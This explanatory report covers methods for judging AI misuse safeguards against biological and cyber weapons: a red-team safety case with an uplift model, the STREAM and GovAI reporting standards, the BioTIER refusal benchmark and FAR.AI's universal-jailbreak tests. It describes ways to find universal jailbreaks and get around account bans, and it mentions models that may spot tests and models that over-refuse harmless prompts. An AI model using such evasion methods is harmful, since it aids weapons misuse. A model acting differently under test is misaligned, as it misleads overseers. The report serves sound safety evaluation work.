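| List the safeguards | Refusal training, filters, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks and daily updates to the filters. |
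| Document the evidence | Ten outside contractors each spent 200 hours on 60 harmful requests. A separate team tried to get around the identity checks. |
| Plan reassessments | Red-teaming continues all year. We recalculate the risk every month and correct any breach within a month. |
| Decide whether this is enough | We estimate an added risk of 0.09 attacks a year. Outside experts reviewed the argument, and we publish it without the test requests. |

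A business that uses the same model through an API could see at once that these answers don't cover its access route.

### From red-teaming to a curve

Clymer and colleagues apply the five principles in one full argument. Their attacker is the novice with less than $30,000, and they define an attempt as more than two weeks of work towards causing large-scale harm. They assume that people who spend less time won't succeed.

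Threat-model experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has got answered after each hour of work. This gives one curve per red-teamer, which contains much more information than a single success rate.

Suppose one red-teamer spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then gets ten answers in two hours. A colleague who needs a new trick for every request also has ten answers after 42 hours. The universal jailbreak is more worrying because the first red-teamer could get the next 50 answers much faster. The first red-teamer's curve shows this, since it is flat for 40 hours and then climbs steeply.

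The red-teamers can do everything a novice could, and more. They can reword requests, split them into parts and start with the easiest. They can search the internet and have a budget to buy jailbreaks on black markets. They can also submit one answer every five minutes and learn its score, a method Anthropic had used in a bug bounty. A real novice gets no score and might waste weeks on a wrong answer, so the scoring should make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

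The red team also needs to be motivated, because safeguards look stronger than they are if the testers don't try hard. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a bonus for getting past the safeguards, replacing those who perform much worse than the others, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer.

In the worked safety case, the developer tests account bans separately. Banning red-teamers during the jailbreak test would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. The developer instead leaves their accounts open, tells them whenever it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their recorded hours. The penalty is based on how long another team takes to get around the identity checks and open a replacement account. If that takes eight hours, a red-teamer who would have lost five accounts has 40 hours added to their recorded time. Experts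 adjust the figure to account for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

Daily updates to the safeguards cause another difficulty, because a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could fulfil every request in an afternoon, before the developer can respond. Clymer and colleagues would therefore update the safeguards during the test after every three fulfilled requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. They call this cautious because, in their example, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. That seems doubtful for a novice who already knows what to ask, since they could collect 60 answers on the day the jailbreak works and use them over the following months.

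### Turning hours into risk

The curves show how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. To find out whether that is enough, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. They write the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from each success. The chance that someone succeeds after investing time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The developer calculates R for a world without the AI model and for a world with the protected model, and the difference is the uplift.

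Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice would make per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get those requests fulfilled. Suppose a novice needs 40 requests fulfilled and would make two a day with an unprotected model, which would take 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 50 instead of day 20, and a novice who quits on day 35 does not reach it.

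(The printed formula for the risk without an AI model contains the success curve for the unprotected model. This is probably a misprint, because the paper defines a separate curve for unaided attempts.)

In this calculation, the AI model affects risk only by saving people time. That leaves out help that no amount of time would replace, such as solving a problem that a novice could never have solved alone. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious enough inputs.

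The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a rating system for cyber jailbreaks that also uses what attackers could do anyway as a baseline. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing models and tools, and three if it gives attackers roughly what an unprotected model would. Other scores cover how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to find and use. The ratings apply to individual jailbreaks and don't estimate how many people would cause harm. The system is a draft, open for comment until December 21, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet.

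### An invented example: 100 novices a year

A simpler version of the uplift model shows which inputs matter most. Suppose 100 novices a year attempt a biological attack. Each succeeds with probability 0.1% unaided and 1% with an unprotected model. Without AI, the expected number of successes is 100 × 0.1% = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If all 100 use an unprotected model, it rises to one a year.

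Now suppose the company adds safeguards, and 90 of the 100 give up on the model and carry on unaided. The other ten get past the safeguards and receive the model's full help. The expected number of successes is

10 × 1% + 90 × 0.1% = 0.19

The uplift is 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09 a year. The company could correctly say that its safeguards remove 90% of the added risk, because they cut the uplift from 0.9 to 0.09. A critic could also correctly say that the protected model nearly doubles the risk of an attack, from 0.1 to 0.19.

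The next table changes only the number of novices who give up on the model.

| Novices who give up on the model | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 85 | 0.235 | 0.135 |
| 90 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 95 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| 99 | 0.109 | 0.009 |

The fictional company had set a limit of 0.1 on the uplift. The uplift is within that limit if 90 people in a hundred give up, but it rises to 0.108 if only 88 do, so an error of two people in a hundred would reverse the decision.

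Errors of similar size in the other inputs matter less. If there are 110 novices instead of 100, and the same share gives up, the uplift rises by a tenth, to 0.099. If the unaided chance of success is 0.2%, the uplift falls slightly, to 0.08. But if the number who give up is a tenth lower, 81 instead of 90, the uplift almost doubles, to 0.171. When most people give up, nearly all the added risk comes from the few who persist, and a small percentage change in how many give up greatly changes how many persist.

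The figure of 90 combines a measurement with a guess. The red team might establish that evading the safeguards takes an extra 30 days, but experts then have to judge what share of novices would put up with that delay. The uplift is 0.09 if they say one in ten and 0.27 if they say three in ten, with the same model, safeguards and test results.

This version is cruder than the one in the paper. It assumes that people either give up or receive the model's full help, whereas a real attacker might collect a few useful answers and then quit. It also assumes that the weeks they wasted don't set back those who give up. The full model handles differences in time better, but it needs the same judgement about persistence. Clymer and colleagues have put an interactive version online that lets anyone change the inputs and see how much the result changes.

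### The one-month deadline

Safeguards can weaken after launch because many more people look for ways around them, and one universal jailbreak can spread quickly. In the example case, the developer launches only if the estimated risk is below its limit, and it keeps red-teaming throughout deployment. If it forecasts that the risk will exceed the limit, it fixes the problem within a month, restricting access to the model if nothing else works. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and expect the right period to depend on the threat.

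The 100-novice example gives a rough idea of what a month can cost. Suppose a universal jailbreak becomes public, and for one month nobody gives up on the model. The uplift for the year is then

11/12 × 0.09 + 1/12 × 0.90 ≈ 0.16

That is well above the company's limit of 0.1. But the calculation overestimates the risk if an attack takes months to prepare, because it assumes that everyone who starts that month has the model's full help until they finish, even after the developer has fixed the problem.

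Clymer and colleagues allow for this by simulating many attempts that begin at different times. With their example settings, the risk crosses the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a one-month deadline leaves some margin. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers, though one that makes the news might well do so.

The deadline fails if someone can cause serious harm with a few requests over a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. Their approach therefore seems better suited to biological weapons than to some cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI both assume that someone making a biological weapon needs help over many steps, but a cyberattacker who needs only one working exploit may finish long before a monthly review.

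Developers can cut off access quickly when they have to, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after the government's order in June 2026. It is harder to know whether a company would withdraw a popular product because the risk estimated by its own model had crossed a threshold.

### Which claims are weakest

The safety case uses all this evidence to support one main claim, that the model doesn't raise the risk above the chosen limit. The table paraphrases the supporting claims and lists the evidence Clymer and colleagues imagine for each, along with the most obvious doubt about it.

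| Claim | Evidence in the example | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Only novices on one route to harm could push the risk above the limit | Experts' reading of capability tests | Experts and funded teams may also benefit |
| Red-teamers are more able than real novices | Hiring, pay and access to resources | Many users search at once and share what they find |
| The test requests represent real ones | Expert judgement | Attackers may take a different route |
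| The model behaves the same in tests and in use | Research on whether models can fake good behaviour | Newer models may recognise tests |
| The uplift model doesn't understate the risk | Expert judgement | Nobody has measured persistence |
| The developer will respond within a month and keep the safeguards in place | The developer's own policies | The company may not follow them |

The claim about red-teamers holds when it compares one expert with one novice. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the AI Security Institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. A novice working alone would probably need much longer, so using six hours in the calculation would overstate the risk. But thousands of people may be trying at the same time, and a novice can copy the best method that any of them publishes.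 This is why Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep searching social media and black markets after launch.

Representative requests are hard to write and share. Clymer and colleagues suggest covering every stage of an attack in realistic proportions and hiding the requests from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. Some requests may be too dangerous to show even to a red team. A developer can use safer substitutes, but must then show that its safeguards treat them like the real requests. In 2025, Anthropic used chemical weapons questions as evidence for its biological filters, which shows how a mismatch can arise. If there are many routes to the same harm, Clymer and colleagues propose testing the easiest one, reasoning that people who can't jailbreak the model for that task probably can't do so for the harder ones.

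Persistence is the weakest part of the case because a developer can't run an experiment on how long would-be mass murderers keep trying. It can improve other parts by hiring better red-teamers or writing more requests. Expert assessment is the only evidence the case lists for the uplift model's inputs and assumptions. The lack of real-world data is also why Anthropic set no numerical target in 2025.

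Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They also warn that a developer who makes every assumption as cautious as possible will "cry wolf" and restrict models that are safe enough. Their reply is convincing as long as the developer shows how the result changes with the guess. For example, the developer could report an uplift "between 0.045 and 0.27, if 5% to 30% of novices persist", so that readers can see how much the result depends on the guess, instead of only 0.09, which looks precise.

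The restriction to novices has become a bigger problem since 2025, because Anthropic and OpenAI now also plan for more capable attackers. An argument about someone with $30,000 doesn't cover them, so a developer would need another safety case with different red-teamers and estimates of persistence.

The claim about behaviour in tests also needs new evidence. Clymer and colleagues judged that language models at the time did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI was writing about training rather than misuse, but safeguards would also look stronger than they are if a model refused more often when it recognised a test.

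Whether a company will keep its safeguards in place depends partly on its managers. The AI Security Institute has written that a full safety case would also argue, for example, that the organisation has an appropriate safety culture and staff with the right training. The example case relies on the developer's written policies and includes no evidence of that kind.

### Has any developer published one?

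No company appears to have published either a completed template or a safety case that derives a numerical estimate of uplift from red-team results. Companies may have filled in the template privately.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report comes fairly close. It uses a specified attacker and red-team results to argue that the safeguards meet a stated standard, but it doesn't estimate how many people would give up. OpenAI keeps its full Safeguards Report for GPT-6 Astra private, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains such an estimate.

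In September 2026, OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star we are building towards", The Indian Express reported. OpenAI was again discussing training. It said that making such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. That difficulty also applies to misuse, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the template blank, because a company can state its assumed attacker and list its safeguards even if it can't calculate a yearly risk.

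In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. It hopes instead to help the industry establish good practice that could later inform formal technical standards. In September, the prime minister had committed to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems.

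## Two reporting standards: STREAM and GovAI's proposal for biological safeguards

Two proposed standards would make it easier to check what AI developers claim about biological weapons. STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of what a model can do. A developer could satisfy every item in it without publishing anything about whether its safeguards work. The other proposal, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, concerns how well safeguards stop people from misusing the model.

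### What STREAM requires

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published the *STREAM (ChemBio)* checklist in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, grouped into six categories, apply to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test a model's chemical and biological abilities.

| Category | Criteria | Example of what a developer must report |
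|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model that the test informs |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions and how the testers graded the answers |
| Model elicitation (how testers get a model's best performance) | 3 | The exact version of the model and any safeguards active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score and its uncertainty |
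| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Which results would have changed the conclusion |

A developer earns half a point for meeting a criterion's stated minimum and a full point for also giving the further details listed under it. For example, if a developer tests a model on only part of a benchmark, it earns half a point for stating how many questions the model answered. Full credit also requires stating the length of the full benchmark and how the developer chose the questions.

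Everything must appear in one document. For example, a company gets no credit for human expert scores published by a benchmark's creators unless it includes them in its own report.

The criteria on threat relevance come closest to a published threat model. At a minimum, the developer must describe the type of attacker, the means of harm (such as a known or new pathogen) and the AI abilities that would help the attacker. For full credit, the developer must also explain why each test is a suitable measure of those abilities and disclose any major limitations.

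In the sample answer, the attackers are a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a tightly controlled pathogen. The imaginary developer assumes that laboratory technique is their main obstacle, so it tests whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. A reader can dispute each step of that reasoning. For example, obtaining the materials may be harder than the technique, in which case the developer has tested the wrong ability.

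The developer must also explain what conclusions a score could support. In the sample answer, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, because multiple-choice questions are easier than helping with real laboratory work. To get full credit, the developer must say whether it chose these ranges before or after running the test.

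The remaining threat criterion requires a sample question and answer, which the developer may redact. More generally, a developer loses no points for withholding sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms this publicly. This arrangement would suit safeguard tests too, since a government tester could vouch for the parts of a threat model that are too dangerous to publish.

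Only one criterion directly concerns safeguards, and it requires the developer to report which ones were active during the test. A developer could meet it by reporting that it tested a version of the model with no safeguards. Readers would then have a good idea of the danger the safeguards need to contain, but they would not know whether the safeguards are effective.

### Three reports from spring 2025

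In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to score the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, so the scores are probably higher than is typical for the industry. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the checklist.

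For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers separately scored every criterion and wrote down their reasons, though only one did this for Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

They first looked at the best reporting anywhere in the three documents. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight and partly met another eight, and no report met the remaining seven. (The total is 23 instead of 28 probably because some criteria are alternatives. A test graded by people doesn't need a description of an automated grader.)

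No single report came close to this combined best. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its laboratory benchmarks, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions about biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google at most 5 of 19.

The companies often left out different details. All three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory problems. Google reported the margin of error but not human experts' scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

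Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how worrying the improvement was. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published research, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, though, so that comparison favours Gemini.

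Small changes to a test can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, using questions with a single right answer. A reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. After OpenAI's report came out, SecureBio, which created the test, recommended a harder format in which the model must pick out every right answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

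None of the three reports included a sample question, full details of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or the specific results that would have overturned the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't show any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether a high score showed that the model could plan an attack or only recall facts.

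For safeguards, the most important omission is the company's failure to say which results would have changed its mind. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra also left this out. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish in advance an indicative list of results that would signal higher risk, without committing to act on it. A company could still use its judgement, but it would have to explain any change of mind.

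The comparison also exposed some weaknesses in STREAM. Reed and colleagues found that scoring "unavoidably required" some personal judgement, which the checklist is supposed to leave little room for. They also think practical obstacles, such as security or commercial secrecy, may explain why no company met certain criteria. They didn't propose dropping any of them, but said the findings could inform later versions of the checklist.

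STREAM covers only one area of risk and one kind of test, which is the limitation McCaslin and colleagues describe most clearly. They expect many of its criteria to apply to red-teaming too, but warn that these would not be enough. A checklist for safeguard tests would also need to cover the access route, the number of attempts and the treatment of banned accounts.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

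GovAI's June 2026 report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, is by Luca Righetti, who worked on both STREAM papers, and Bhuvana Sudarshan, who studies biological threat models. It responds to the lack of an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. The report has not been formally peer reviewed. It makes seven recommendations, which fall into four groups.

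Two recommendations would make results comparable across companies. Developers would report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the false-positive rate on harmless requests. They would also report robustness in a standard way, covering how easily people can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs afterward. Performance after a jailbreak matters because jailbreaks can make a model less useful, as they seemed to in Anthropic's 2025 red-team exercise.

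GovAI also recommends that developers report separately on whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, rather than once per model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show why, as do the ordinary and Daybreak accounts for GPT-6 Astra.

Companies usually attach safeguards to broad tiers of capability, but a model can become much more helpful to an attacker without leaving its tier, as Anthropic's difficult judgement about Mythos 5 suggests. GovAI recommends that developers specify how requirements rise with uplift within a tier, so that a model near the top needs stronger protection than one that has just entered. It also recommends that they report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge.

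The last two recommendations protect legitimate science. As models become more useful to scientists, developers should give vetted researchers special access. If they relax the model's restrictions for these researchers, they should add oversight to compensate. For instance, a company that turns off a filter for a university laboratory could monitor the laboratory's account more closely in case someone steals it.

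The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) had proposed vetted access five months earlier, with tiers of access to specialised biological software and criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user. It argues that managing access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool.

### A shared benchmark in practice

In July 2026, SecureBio released a benchmark of the kind GovAI recommends. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 542 prompts, which 15 specialists wrote. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some deliberately touch on dangerous subjects.

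Of the 398 risky prompts, 149 concern research that verified scientists may legitimately need. Answering one of these is a failure on a public account but may be correct on a vetted one, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret unless the developer says which configuration it tested.

The researchers sent each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers. The share of risky prompts refused ranged from 5.6% for the most permissive model to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6 also refused 23.7% of the harmless prompts, more than any other model, while most models refused fewer than 2%. Without the second figure, Sonnet 4.6 would simply look like the best. (Its mistakes were mostly on questions close to the boundary, so an ordinary biology student would probably see far fewer refusals.)

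The four strictest models refused about 95% of risky prompts overall but answered up to 83% of those on one subject, which SecureBio leaves unnamed for safety. That subject accounted for 42% to 45% of the risky prompts these models failed to refuse. Most of the 52 models answered every risky prompt on it.

Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models on July 2, a few weeks after the first run.

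| Model | Risky prompts refused, May | Risky prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

With the same prompts and grading, none of Gemini's refusals came from API-level safeguards in May, but almost all of them did in July. Google had apparently added safeguards around the model without changing its name. Gemini's results on harmless prompts barely changed, so the new safeguards seem to have affected ordinary users little, at least on this test.

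GPT-5.5 was much stricter than Gemini in the May results, but by July Gemini was the stricter of the two. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores change even from one day to the next. A safeguard result therefore needs a date as well as a configuration, and these changes seem to strengthen the case for GovAI's recommendation on reassessment.

BioTIER covers only part of what GovAI wants, though. It uses single, direct questions, without jailbreaks or follow-up messages, and it records whether the model gave a substantive answer but not whether the answer was correct or useful. A skilled attacker could still get answers within an hour from a model that refuses 96% of these prompts.

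### Safeguard levels and threat actors

GovAI acknowledges that today's evaluations mostly test model-level safeguards and leave out some of a company's other defences, including access controls and monitoring after release. Following all seven recommendations would therefore not be enough to show that a service is safe.

To begin closing this gap, the report outlines the questions evaluators would need to answer about all of a company's defences. It also sketches how to combine the answers into "safeguard levels", which would be a basis for judging whether a deployment is adequately protected against different threat actors.

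Suppose a hypothetical scale on which a level 1 service can stop a novice with one account. A level 2 service can also stop a small group that buys jailbreaks and opens many accounts, and a level 3 service can stop a funded team able to take over a vetted laboratory's account. A company could then claim level 2 for its chat product and level 1 for its API. A tester could try to disprove each claim because it would be tied to a specific kind of attacker.

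The right defences also depend on the attacker. RAND (2026), announcing a report on AI and biological weapons, suggests that cutting off information and materials may disrupt a lone individual with few resources. Well-funded groups and states are harder to stop this way, and may respond more to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught. A level for funded groups would therefore depend heavily on monitoring, which current tests leave out.

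Combining the answers into one level is difficult. A company could score 5 out of 5 for its filters, 5 for monitoring and 1 for identity checks. Its average would be almost 4, even though a banned user could return the same afternoon. Using the lowest score instead would be too harsh on a company whose monitoring catches returning users quickly. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem in their safety case by counting account bans as hours of delay. This works for bans, but the effect of fear of arrest is harder to express in hours.

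The Frontier Model Forum made no claims in its 2025 taxonomy of biological safeguards about which combination of safeguards is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

Even a well-chosen level for one service can miss an attacker who uses several. In BioTIER, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together answered 9.3% more risky questions than GPT-5.5 alone. Each company might see only a few harmless-looking requests. RAND argues that noticing patterns across companies requires shared infrastructure that no single company can build.

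### Cost, gaming and paperwork

The objection that reporting takes too much work is weak for STREAM, because developers mostly report what they have already done, many criteria take only a few sentences, and McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template. Some of what was missing from the 2025 reports, such as expert scores, was already in the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

GovAI's proposal would take more work, because each configuration needs its own tests. A company with four access routes and three classes of user has 12 configurations. Running BioTIER ten times on each would produce 65,040 replies, which software can grade. But if each configuration also needed 100 hours of expert red-teaming, the total would be 1,200 hours, repeated whenever the safeguards changed much. GovAI limits its recommendation to major configurations, and a company could test a filter once for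 several products if it showed that they share it.

Because the benchmark is shared, a company could also train its model to refuse BioTIER's prompts without making it any better at recognising other dangerous requests. The harmless prompts prevent a model from scoring well by refusing everything. Marshall and colleagues have also kept some prompts hidden. If a model refused 95% of the known prompts but only 70% of the hidden ones, they would have reason to suspect that the company had trained it on the known prompts.

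The hidden prompts can't test for a danger that nobody thought to include. If every company builds its safeguards around the same benchmark, they may all miss the same dangers, so Marshall and colleagues recommend varied attacks and regular revisions. A regulator that relied on one benchmark would also want to know who could change it. Several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER's development, although the researchers state that funders had no role in its content or analysis.

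The complaint about paperwork is harder to answer because STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so a company can meet it with badly flawed tests. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, arguing that a full report lets readers find the flaws. They also removed vague questions that a company could answer with empty text. But each criterion is worth at most one point, and a company earns as much for giving the number of questions in a test as for stating what would have changed its conclusion. A report could score highly and still leave out the most important answers, so readers should look at the individual criteria.

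Good reporting also can't fix a test that no longer distinguishes between models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have quickly reached the top of the publicly described benchmarks, and that it is hard to know what this implies for real biological risk. Epoch adds that companies disclose very little about most of their other biological tests. Even a standard that rewards paperwork would improve the reporting of those tests.

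Safeguard levels would be more vulnerable to this problem than a checklist, because companies could advertise a single grade. A customer who sees "level 2" may never ask which attacker it refers to or when the company last ran the tests.

### Adoption

The 2025 comparison cannot show whether companies adopted STREAM, because all three reports came out before STREAM did. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. People at leading AI companies had commented on drafts of the checklist, but this did not commit the companies to using it.

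Developers already do some of what GovAI advises, but this does not mean they have adopted its proposal. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users for access to advanced capabilities and monitor accounts. Anthropic was already vetting some customers in 2025, before GovAI's report. OpenAI also published some of Astra's results by type of account.

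Marshall and colleagues cite GovAI's report when they call for standard evaluation and reporting. NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, have launched a separate working group on tests of biological capability, with experts from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its project overview, NTI (2026) says that a test result describes a system that includes safeguards as well as the model and its tools, and that changing any of these can change the result.

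## Independent tests of safeguards

Outsiders can find serious weaknesses in a model's safeguards with only API access. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested models from four companies. It found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, made by SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't try attacks that adapt to the model, which would probably have been the most dangerous to both.

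### How FAR.AI ran its tests

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,500 test inputs, each of which could carry any harmful request. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random from 67 mostly public techniques. An experienced red-teamer built the other 500 from the same techniques, choosing combinations that tend to work.

The requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each domain. Half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

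Sending every request with every input would have cost too much, so the researchers tested inputs in three rounds. An input first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. In the third round, it counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of all 72 requests.

| Model | Week of test | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random inputs | From 500 expert inputs | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
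|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July 13 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 29 | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 13 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 13 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain |

The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded none. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after it returned from suspension, so the result applies to the restored product and not to the launch safeguards that officials questioned in June.

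The expert's inputs worked far more often than the random ones. For Grok 4.5, 77% of them were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random inputs. The leaderboard therefore gives results for two kinds of attacker, which few developers' reports do. Both did best in the same domains, so cheap random testing seems to show where a model is weak even though it greatly understates how easily a skilled person could exploit the weakness. (The 385 successes are not 385 separate flaws, because many of the inputs share parts.)

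Safeguards appeared stronger in biology. Random inputs produced no universal jailbreak in that domain for any of the four models, and the expert found none for Grok 4.5, compared with ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. But the zero counts depend on automated grading. When FAR.AI staff checked 600 replies by hand, they found that the graders had missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology. If the graders missed a third of the successes for every input, an input that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The errors must have been uneven, since ten inputs passed on Grok 4.3, but some working inputs may have scored below the threshold.

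Grading errors are less likely to explain Anthropic's and OpenAI's counts of zero. The staff read 100 replies from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after rechecking disputed cases, found no successful jailbreaks. Across all 600 replies, the graders missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

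Before publishing, FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report so that they could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards.

### What the $58 covers

The cost estimate assumes someone who already has FAR.AI's tools and tries random inputs one at a time. They test each input on eight requests and drop it if fewer than half succeed. Otherwise, they test it on about 100 requests, and they stop searching once an input succeeds on at least 75% of them.

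The estimated cost is roughly the price of a request times the average number of requests per input times the number of inputs the person has to try. Timm and colleagues raise the estimate when the successful inputs closely resemble one another, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks.

The $58 buys a jailbreak that works in at least one of the five domains. A jailbreak for chemical weapons would cost about $102 on Grok 4.5 or $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures leave out the cost of building the tools, and the researchers warn that for people who don't have those tools, the figures are useful only for comparing models.

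The estimate also leaves out account bans. About one random input in 16 was universal for Grok 4.5. Screening 16 inputs takes 128 harmful requests, and confirming one takes about 100 more. If a company closed each account after ten such requests, the attacker would need more than 20 accounts, and opening them could easily cost more than the requests.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers could calculate only a lower bound. They had drawn 1,000 inputs from a pool of more than 100 million possible combinations. If 0.3% of that pool worked, the chance of missing every working input would be

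(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Finding no working inputs makes it unlikely that more than 0.3% of the pool works. But the pool has 100 million inputs, so as many as 300,000 could still work.

Timm and colleagues convert this limit into a dollar cost. They write that if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. This claim is too strong because the figure is an average for someone who searches the same pool at random. A real attacker might get lucky on the first day, use a better method or copy a jailbreak from a forum.

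The bound is also the same wherever random testing found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't show which of these models is safest. If FAR.AI had tested ten times as many inputs without success, the bound would have risen about tenfold even though the safeguards hadn't changed.

### The attacker FAR.AI had in mind

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says that evaluators should be explicit about what their tests are for, and that a test may represent typical users, specialists or malicious users. FAR.AI clearly had malicious users in mind, but it doesn't specify how many attackers there are, how well trained they are or how much time they have. Its method implies someone with programming skills or ready-made tools and a few hundred dollars, whom bans wouldn't stop.

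The access route is clearer. The testers used each company's API, sending one message and sometimes a follow-up written in advance. A score for Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore doesn't show how the Gemini app would respond.

The output type was a written answer. To count as a success, the answer had to be relevant and specific enough to act on, but the researchers did not check whether it was correct or how much uplift it gave. They also did not let the models use tools or carry out an attack over many steps, so Fable 5's zero for cyberattacks is no evidence about the long attacks that most worried Anthropic.

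The researchers left out attacks that repeatedly query a model and adapt to its responses, because these were too expensive to run at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the omission matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's own attack had gotten single harmful answers past Fable 5's launch safeguards within hours.

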